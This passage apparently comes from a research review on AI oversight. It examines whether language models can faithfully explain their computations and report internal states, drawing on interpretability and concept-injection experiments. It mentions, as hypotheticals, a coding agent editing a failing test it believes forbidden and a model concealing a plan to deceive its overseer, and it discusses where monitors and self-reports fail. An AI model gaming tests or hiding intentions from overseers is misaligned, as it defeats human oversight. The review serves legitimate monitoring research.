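The brief describes its recommendations as considerations that other concerns may override, which leaves developers a good deal of room. For example, it says that training a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers, known as process supervision, could make the model safer but its chain of thought less useful to a monitor, and that this might still be the right choice. The brief also doesn't say how to tell when interpretability gives "similar" insight. It does call for standard tests of how well people can monitor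 a chain of thought, and developers could try to apply the same tests to decoded activations, for example by giving one monitor the written reasoning and another the decoded log of the same planted violations.

The preference also concerns architecture alone, so following it wouldn't stop better pretraining from moving reasoning out of the text.

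## Whether a model can say how it reached an answer

As models do more of their reasoning in their activations, an overseer who wants to know how a model reached an answer has to ask it or examine its internals. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did both for the same arithmetic problem, and the model's explanation did not match what they found inside it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "95" to 36 + 59 without writing any working. Two paths inside the model handled the sum in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits and worked like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model then combined the two results. If the estimate is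 right to within five, the answer lies between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method schools teach, and it is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the school method finds the ones digit before the tens digit, while the computation the researchers traced ran two paths in parallel and had no step that carried a 1.

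The researchers traced how Claude did the sum by building a stand-in for the model. It approximates Claude's layers using features, which are patterns of activation that people can often interpret. The researchers ran the sum through the stand-in and drew a graph of how features contributed to each other and to the answer. To find out what each feature stood for, they checked when it was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, a feature for rough size is active along a diagonal band, while a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active at evenly spaced points. Finally, they suppressed groups of features in Claude itself and checked that the output changed as they expected from the graph.

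Because that last step tests the original model, the internal account is more than a plausible story. But the stand-in doesn't reproduce everything the model computes, and the researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Claude's stated method is the one we would expect from its training text. Textbooks and homework forums often explain column addition, and hardly anyone has written down a method that estimates the total while looking up the last digit. A model that has learned to continue text will therefore describe carrying when someone asks how to add. But it learned to add by predicting sums wherever they occur, and no text described the circuits that this training produced. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model learns to do something and learns to explain it through separate processes. Ordinary training also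 does little to make the explanation match the computation, since both methods give 95.

Claude may have answered a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. "How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification, and a user who asks it probably wants a method they can follow. A single exchange shows that the model's default explanation was wrong, but it doesn't rule out that training or a better question could produce a correct one.

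### What people can and cannot report

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied it had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have.

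Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a cause, they apply a theory about what would plausibly produce such a judgement, and an observer who knows only the situation tends to give the same explanation. If the theory happens to be right, so is their report, even though they did not reach it by introspection. Claude's account of the sum closely fits this description.

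Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the value of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People can say what they are attending to while they work. A person who calculates 17 × 6 − 35 aloud will say "102" on the way, and speaking may slow the calculation without changing its steps. An explanation given afterwards relies on memory, which is incomplete, and asking about causes encourages people to fill the gaps by inference. People can't report steps they never attended to. The shoppers had presumably paid no attention to position, so they couldn't have reported its effect however they were questioned. The same applies to practised skills, which is why most adults can't say how they know that 6 + 9 is 15.

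Ericsson and Simon consider thinking aloud good evidence in people because it doesn't change their thinking. A language model told to think aloud takes its own words as input, so its computation differs from the one that produces a direct answer. A model that writes no chain of thought therefore can't provide an equivalent of think-aloud reports, the better kind of human evidence.

Forgetting is also a different problem for models, because the activations behind an answer stay available while the exchange remains in the input. But information can't move back down the layers, so something an 80-layer model first computes at layer 70 reaches later tokens only in their last ten layers, which may be too few to put it into words.

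The experiments with invented characters such as Gregor Samsa suggest an obstacle of this kind. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, the model that accurately reported its preferences responded five or six layers earlier than the one that didn't. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40, and its reports became markedly better. They hypothesize that the model has to store a preference early enough that its existing machinery for putting things into words can use it.

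Researchers can also run tests on models that they can't run on people. Nisbett and Wilson could infer the effect of position only from the whole group, because nobody could show one shopper the same stockings again as if for the first time. A researcher can give a model the same question twice, with and without a hint, in separate conversations. If the model always gives its single most likely answer, the comparison shows whether the hint changed the answer in that case. Researchers can then check the model's individual report against that result, which they can't do when answers vary at random from run to run, and use such checks to train models to give better reports.

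### Reporting how much each factor counts

Atkinson and colleagues used a design from *Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025). Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 characters, whose hidden weights ranged from −100 to 100. In the tests, the models answered only "A" or "B", with no working. The researchers then compared these choices with the weights the models stated.

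The correlation between the stated weights and the weights the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For copies that weren't trained on the choices and could rely only on common sense, it was 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' reports therefore contained information about their own choices that general knowledge couldn't supply, although a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation.

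Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights by showing each model the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers asked the models about choices by 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, so people also do much better on this task than the stocking study suggests.

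The training examples contained random weights, so they can't have taught the models which cereals people like. But the examples may have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly, which could account for part of the gain on the new characters. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since the models may have learned to choose and to report separately. Atkinson and colleagues later found evidence that choosing and reporting share machinery, but in a different family of models.

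Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (trained connection strengths), showed signs of reporting its new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers can't explain. An overseer who trusted those reports would have done worse than one who ignored them.

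An accurate report of a model's attribute weights shows how much each attribute affects its choices, but not the steps it takes to choose, because different procedures can fit the same weights about equally well. The model might add up all five attributes, or it might compare the options on the most important one first and look at the others only when the options are close.

### Training a model to explain its own computation

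A more direct approach is to run an experiment on a model, record the result and train a model to predict it in words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with three kinds of question.

In one experiment, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. They asked the model how its answer would change if the hint were removed. A reply counted as correct only if it correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right in 8.9% of cases. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in roughly half. After training, it was right in 83.4% of cases.

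Another kind of question came closer to the model's internal process. The model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced the activations at one word, in one block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. They then asked the model to predict the result. Training raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 64.0%. The question included the replacement activations, so the model was predicting the effect of something it had been given, not reporting a step it had noticed by itself.

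To test whether a model can explain its own behaviour better than another model can, Li, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B's behaviour, using the same examples Qwen3-8B had learned from. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1% on hints and 54.1% on replaced activations, 25 and 10 points below Qwen3-8B. The gap is evidence of privileged access.

The third kind of question complicates this result. Here the models described what individual features of Llama-3.1-8B stood for, and a language model compared their descriptions with reference labels on a scale from 0 to 100:

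| Model that describes Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after researchers aligned its activations with the smaller model's | 74.1 |

Closely related models did as well at explaining a model as the model itself, and the largest model did worst until the researchers made its activations more compatible. The advantage seems to come from similar activations rather than from being the same model. This could be convenient for an overseer, because a developer could train a copy of a model to explain the original and leave the original unchanged, as the researchers did in these experiments.

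Strictly speaking, then, each trained model was explaining an earlier version of itself. Training changes a model's behaviour as well as its explanations, so a model that had only memorised the explanations it was trained on would keep describing behaviour it no longer showed. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in its answers. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour in 79% of cases on questions with hints, 82% when it judged users' moral dilemmas, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better.

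Guo and colleagues also found signs that the answer and the explanation share internal machinery in the hint task. They replaced activations at many points in the network and measured how far each replacement shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. By contrast, Claude's two accounts of addition apparently came from different sources.

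It is still unclear when this works. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly made at least 40% of the training explanations wrong. It survived, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, when all the explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose correct explanations differ from Qwen3-8B's in 47% of cases. Random errors may do more harm than consistent differences between two models. The researchers also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so nobody knows whether a model trained to explain the effect of hints could explain an influence its developers hadn't thought of.

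*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that training a model on a task isn't enough to make its explanations faithful. Training on constructed explanations made models' explanations more faithful in most settings, while training on the correct answers often raised faithfulness by less than 0.01 points or lowered it.

### When a wrong explanation predicts well

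Some explanations are informative without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one answer helps a predictor guess the model's answers to related questions. As a control, the researchers substituted an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family. In all five families they tested, the model's own explanation helped more, a difference that a generic justification can't account for.

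An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still be wrong about the process that produced them. Someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying the 1 will correctly predict that it answers 37 + 59 with 96. The school method and the two parallel paths give the same results whenever both work, so only unusual errors or interventions on the network could distinguish them. The hint experiments are open to a similar doubt. A model can learn to say "without the hint I would have answered C" by working out what it would answer, without any access to how the hint changed its answer. That reply would be true and useful, but it would only describe the model's behaviour.

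Asking a model for its intermediate results doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answers "67" and later reports 102 as an intermediate result may have done the multiplication only when asked. The report would be more convincing if it described an unusual method that the model had used, which Claude's report failed to do.

### Asking whether anything was altered

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) tests whether models can report a change to their own computation. Ferrara gives a model an ordinary benchmark question, alters one component inside the network and asks the model whether its computation has changed. In sham runs, the model gets the same questions with nothing altered, so a model that always claims to notice a change scores no better than chance.

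None of the eight models, which had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, could tell altered runs from sham runs to any useful degree. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 matched pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Qwen2.5-7B almost always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B usually said that something had. In the smaller set of trials that covered all eight models, Mistral-7B's readable answers reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 89% of sham runs.

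A simple classifier could nevertheless detect the alteration from the activations in the altered layer, with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. In later layers, closer to the output, it made no errors on the 48 test examples. Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", but its average stated confidence was 0.62 when something had changed and 0.86 when nothing had. After Ferrara trained a version of the model to report such alterations, that version correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test using alterations it hadn't seen in training.

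This is strong evidence for decoding a model's activations rather than asking it, because it shows that a model can carry information all the way to its last layers and still not put it into words. It is weaker evidence about how models explain their ordinary reasoning. The alterations came from outside, and normal training doesn't reward a model for noticing them, whereas a model's own reasons at least help produce its answer. Ferrara acknowledges that the design supports conclusions about unaltered computation only indirectly. Ferrara also extends the warning to chain-of-thought monitoring, but this doesn't quite follow, because a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor as working memory even if the model can't describe its own activations.

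### Which reports have been shown to track the computation

The best-supported process reports are about what an answer depends on. After training, Qwen3-8B could say whether a hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, and evidence of shared machinery suggests it was doing more than reciting. Even before training to report, GPT-4o could state moderately well how much each attribute counted in a choice between two products. The evidence on moral judgements and refusals is similar, but weaker for refusals. All these tasks have short answers and only a few possible influences, which researchers chose in advance.

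No experiment here shows a model correctly describing the steps behind an answer it gave without written working. Training a model to do this would require many examples in which researchers already know the steps. A method that gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts can't yet supply those examples for long tasks. The addition example is one of the few cases where the steps are known, and the model, which hadn't been trained to report its steps, described them incorrectly.

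Developers could therefore ask the coding agent that edited a failing test, "Would you have edited the test if the program had been easy to fix?" Asking "Why did you edit the test?" could lead the agent to invent an explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Developers can check the answer to the first question by running the task again with an easier program, and they could use many such checks to train the agent's replies. If the replies became reliable, developers could skip the rerun, which would help most when the original conditions are hard to recreate. So far, researchers have tested this kind of training only on single answers, not on an agent that has taken hundreds of actions.

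## Whether a model can detect its own internal states

Rerunning a task can show what the coding agent's edit to the test depended on, but not whether the agent thought the edit was forbidden while making it. To report that reliably, the agent would need some way of detecting its own internal state. Ferrara's small models failed to detect when someone had altered their computation. Larger models have done better in similar experiments, though researchers disagree about what those models detect.

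### What counts as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, contrast this "thin" definition with a "thicker" one from Song and colleagues (2025). The thicker definition also requires privileged access, meaning that the report must be more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same or less computation.

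Suppose an agent has failed ten times to fix a program and says "I'm not confident this will work." If low confidence inside the network helped to produce that sentence, the report meets the thin definition. But anyone who read the transcript would make the same guess from the ten failures, so the report fails the thicker test. An overseer who already has the transcript learns something new from the report only if it passes both.

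In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses a stricter definition of introspection than Comsa and Shanahan's. A model's report of its state must be accurate and grounded, and it must also depend on the state through a route inside the network, which rules out a model that works out its state by rereading its own text. The model must also register that it is in the state before it says so. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because of the push, without having first registered the state. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments test this last requirement only indirectly.

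In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose a similar central requirement, that a system represent its own state as a state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate without meeting this requirement. An overseer could still use such an alarm, but an alarm for one kind of disturbance gives no reason to expect that the system can also report its beliefs or plans.

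### Predicting one's own behaviour

Much of the current debate began with *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), which trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to predict what the first would do. The first model's predictions were more accurate. For example, the question might be "If someone asked you to name an animal, would the name end in a vowel?" The second model has seen many of the first model's answers, but only the first can work out its own answer and check the last letter.

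Song and colleagues object that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. According to Lindsey's summary, they found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would produce. The objection is consistent with the finding that close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as it did. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its behaviour by simulating its own forward pass, which would give it privileged access without requiring it to monitor its states.

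Simulation may be good enough for an overseer interested in dispositions. If the coding agent correctly predicts that it would edit a failing test under time pressure, the developer can use the prediction regardless of how the agent made it. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to take risky options described themselves as risk-seeking. But an agent could predict its behavior correctly and still be unable to say what state it was in at a particular moment.

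### Planting a concept and asking about it

To test a model's report about a momentary state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey therefore creates the state himself, using a method called concept injection. He adds activations for a known concept to a model and tests whether the model detects them.

He first extracts a vector for the concept. For "bread", he prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

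v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

In a new conversation, he tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. In some runs he adds the vector at a chosen layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The strength α controls the size of the change. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't infer the answer from it.

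Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies, counting a reply as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", and the model could then notice the odd word in its own text. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer.

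Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded in about 20% of runs when Lindsey used a suitable injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Other Claude models mostly did worse. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 runs without one, though that many runs can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. False alarms were common in some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

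Many of the failures would worry an overseer. The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept. After an injection of "ocean", one reply reported no injected thought even though the concept affected its wording: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The success rate also depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of 50 injected runs, compared with 20% of runs without an injection. Only two of the 50 replies showed any sign of noticing the concept. An overseer who suspects a problem but can't say what kind would be asking a similarly open question.

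### Whether the injection just makes "yes" more likely

An injected vector might only make a model more inclined to answer yes, without the model noticing anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

Small models fail the same test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes asking them questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, under identical injections. The injections pushed the models towards answering "yes" to these questions too, and that push accounted for all of the apparent detection.

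Lederman and Mahowald used two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found little general bias towards yes. They then tried questions closer to the original. When asked whether another model had received an injection, the models said yes at many layers as often as they did about themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of coherent runs that it could feel hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the controls don't explain away all of the detection. But an injection evidently also makes the model say false things about its condition, and an overseer who asked only whether it had received an injection could not tell such false claims from real detection.

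In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how Gemma 3 27B detects concept vectors injected into its activations. At their main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections and raised no false alarms. They also took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single direction that pushes the model towards yes can't explain this, because the opposite direction should push it towards no.

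They traced the detection to two groups of features. The "gates" promote the answer "no", and are most active when nothing has been injected and less active as an injection grows stronger. The "evidence carriers" are in earlier layers. Hundreds of thousands of these features each respond weakly to certain kinds of change, and together they suppress the gates.

When the researchers set the gates back to their ordinary levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' injected levels into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. The model's reports therefore depend on an internal signal, and changing that signal can produce a false report.

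### What training does to these reports

Gemma's base version, which has had only pretraining, reported an injection in roughly 40% of runs whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced when the ability to detect injections appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published its intermediate versions. The model gained the ability during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It did not yet have it after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage that teaches a model to imitate example replies. Neither kind of training involved injected thoughts.

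Some training also seems to hide the ability. Training a model to refuse certain requests may teach it to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusal, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The researchers call that rise modest, but if the state occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, fewer than 1 in 100 of the altered model's reports would be true. They got better results with a single vector added at one layer in every run. They trained it on 400 concepts, and on 100 others it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms.

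A denial from an ordinary chat model may therefore reflect a trained habit of saying no. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found the same in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. When they added to the prompt a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

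### Detecting that something is there without knowing what

In Lindsey's experiment, the model succeeded only if it both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate abilities and that only the first involves introspection. On their account, the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses the concept. When it guesses correctly, it does so because the injected vector is still pushing it towards the word.

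They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. The table shows their results alongside the others. The rates for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each column and are based only on coherent replies, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
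| Gemma 3 27B, weaker injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Qwen's other guesses leaned towards concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. These errors are evidence against partial access to the injected concept, which should sometimes produce related guesses, such as "flour" or "toast" for "bread".

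Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change naming and detection separately. They replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the injected word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of naming the concept correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detecting the injection by up to 11.4. In another experiment, they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, and correct naming dropped sharply, as one would expect if the continued injection had been supplying the name.

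Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that a model can identify an injected concept. They injected one of nine concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, then measured how much information the model's answer gave about which concept it was. With the informative prompt, the answer carried 1.05 bits, about a third of the 3.2 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design doesn't distinguish a model that recognises the concept from one in which the earlier injection has merely made the word more likely.

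Macar and colleagues' results suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities, at least in Gemma. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, whereas naming improved towards the late layers, and the two relied on largely different mechanisms. An overseer would usually need both, because a report that "something in my processing is unusual" might justify a closer look at a session but wouldn't show whether the agent is planning sabotage or has met a strange file name.

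### Unusual states and unusual prompts

A model that reports a change to its activations may be detecting only that its current state is odd. Lindsey's runs could not separate the two, because the model's state was odd in exactly the runs where someone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of run, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but nobody alters the activations.

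Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms in ordinary runs and a fair number of correct detections. But they often labelled the gaslight runs as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting altered activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-way test.

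Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular, but they don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach a model to tell the two interventions apart. Their result is compatible with Lindsey's definition, which allows that a model may register only some property of an injected thought, such as its being out of place. The result mainly limits what an overseer can infer from a model's "yes", and the overseer may not need the model to make the distinction, because a monitor can check the log for a strange prompt.

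Singh and colleagues also re-examined an older kind of test, in which the model receives examples labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had taken success at this as evidence that models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numerical codes for the input words, before any layer had processed them. It matched or beat the language model, so knowing the text was enough to do well on the task. When they instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unconnected to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

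### States that a decoder finds and the model doesn't report

Asking a model where an injection occurred, rather than whether one occurred, avoids a bias towards answering yes. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which had been altered. They also trained an activation probe to answer the same question.

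The researchers tracked the accuracy of the probe and of the model's own answers through pretraining. Early on, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, one in nine. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. When the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy was 37.7%.

A model can therefore hold a clear trace of a change long before it can report the change. Rubin and colleagues also conclude that a model that does report it may be using very shallow information, because the architecture carries the trace forward and makes it easy to find. In untrained networks with random weights, a probe placed just after the list of sentences identified the altered sentence in 31.5% of runs, compared with 11.5% without an injection. Success on this task gives little reason to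 think that a model could report a plan or a belief.

Their probe isn't a finished monitoring tool either, since it needed hundreds of labelled examples and was sensitive to changes in the text and the numbering. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes the same gap between decoding and reporting for a state that matters more to behaviour, a "pain" state injected into models. The state changes what the models do, a decoder can still find it where the answer forms, and the models can be trained to name it without error. Without that training, they reported it no more often than in matched controls, whichever way they were asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

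Some of the information missing from a model's self-reports seems to be lost near the output. Lederman and Mahowald read off which word the middle layers favoured in runs where the model denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar signal fade in the final layers of their model. Someone with access to the earlier layers could use the signal, but a person reading the reply sees only the denial.

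### Rating a state with a number

Injected concepts are artificial, and states that arise in ordinary use would matter more for monitoring. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four such states: how happy, interested, focused or impulsive a model is. They define each state only by where the model's activations lie between two opposite ways of responding, and take no position on whether models feel anything. To build each probe, they instructed a model to respond in each way and took the difference between the average activations.

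The paper revises *Quantitative Introspection*, which the two had released in March 2026 with a much more hopeful conclusion. There, they asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to rate its state from 0 to 9 during a conversation. The digit it printed carried little information, because it kept giving the same few numbers. They therefore calculated an average from the probabilities the model assigned to each digit:

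rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

If a model gives 90% probability to "7" and 10% to "6", its rating is 6.9. If the split later becomes 60 to 40, the rating falls to 6.6, although the most likely digit is still 7. Ratings calculated this way correlated with the probes at 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the state. Calculating the rating from a single reply requires access to the probabilities. A chat customer could approximate it by asking the same question many times from the same point in the conversation and averaging the answers, if the service samples its replies at random.

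*Don't Ask* tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, across 100 conversations each. Martorell and Bianchi read the probe twice, once during the model's last reply before the rating question and once as it began to answer. They also adjusted for drift in the ratings and probe scores over each conversation. The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, the earlier probe reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, while the later one explained 13.6%.

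Asking the model about its state changed that state, shifting the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the score just as far. If an overseer asks an agent how it felt during a task, the agent may therefore rate a state that the question produced.

The ratings also distinguished poorly between states. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. *Quantitative Introspection* had reported a correlation of 0.93 between Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating and the happiness probe. In the new analysis, that rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Ratings of the user's state also varied with the model's ratings of its own state.

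Yet when Martorell and Bianchi shifted the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. That causal link makes the rating introspection by Comsa and Shanahan's definition, but the rating is still a bad measurement of the state the overseer wanted to know about. The study is limited because it used one wording for each state, models compressed to save memory, and no reasoning before the rating. Among the model sizes tested, larger models were no better at reporting the state they were in before the question.

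### What a monitor could use now

An overseer could use a model's predictions about its own behaviour, because they can be checked against what the model later does. Reports of momentary states are much less useful. Suppose a state occurs naturally in 1 of 1,000 sessions and, generously, that Opus 4.1 reports it in 20% of the sessions where it occurs, the same rate at which it reports injected concepts. If the model reports nothing, the probability that the state is present falls only from 0.1% to about 0.08%. If the model reports the state, the probability rises to about 17% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in other sessions, but to only 0.7% with a rate of 3%. The 100 clean runs in Lindsey's test are too few to distinguish between those two rates.

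A developer can therefore use a model's report of something unusual, at most, as a reason to add the session to the review queue, and only after measuring false alarms on many ordinary sessions. A developer with access to the activations can use a probe instead, or use one to check the reports. Numeric ratings shouldn't count as measurements of an earlier state unless someone has shown that they track that state for that model and question.

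Developers could also train models to report their internal states more accurately, but the results depend on the training method. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. Ordinary training led them to rely on other signals that correlated with the right one. Training on cases in which the researchers had changed the signal itself produced more accurate reports, especially on unfamiliar data. This works for a neuron because researchers can set its value precisely, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for an intention.

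One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer than his others to testing whether a model can detect its own intentions. He asked a model to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the same vector after the prefilled reply had no such effect.

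The model's answer therefore drew on its earlier activations, as a report of an intention should. But the "intention" was to say a single word, and the experiment worked by getting the model to say it had intended a word it hadn't chosen. A plan to deceive an overseer may extend over many steps and have no known vector. A model with such a plan may also have a reason to deny it, which the model in this experiment did not.

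An injected concept is also easier to notice because it doesn't belong. Gemma's evidence carriers respond to a disturbance, and the models in Singh's experiment reacted to an odd prompt in much the same way. The coding agent's belief that editing the test is forbidden would come from reading its instructions, and an intention to edit the test anyway would come from working on the task. Neither is a disturbance, so a mechanism that detects disturbances may not respond to them.

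## Whether translating activations into words does better than asking

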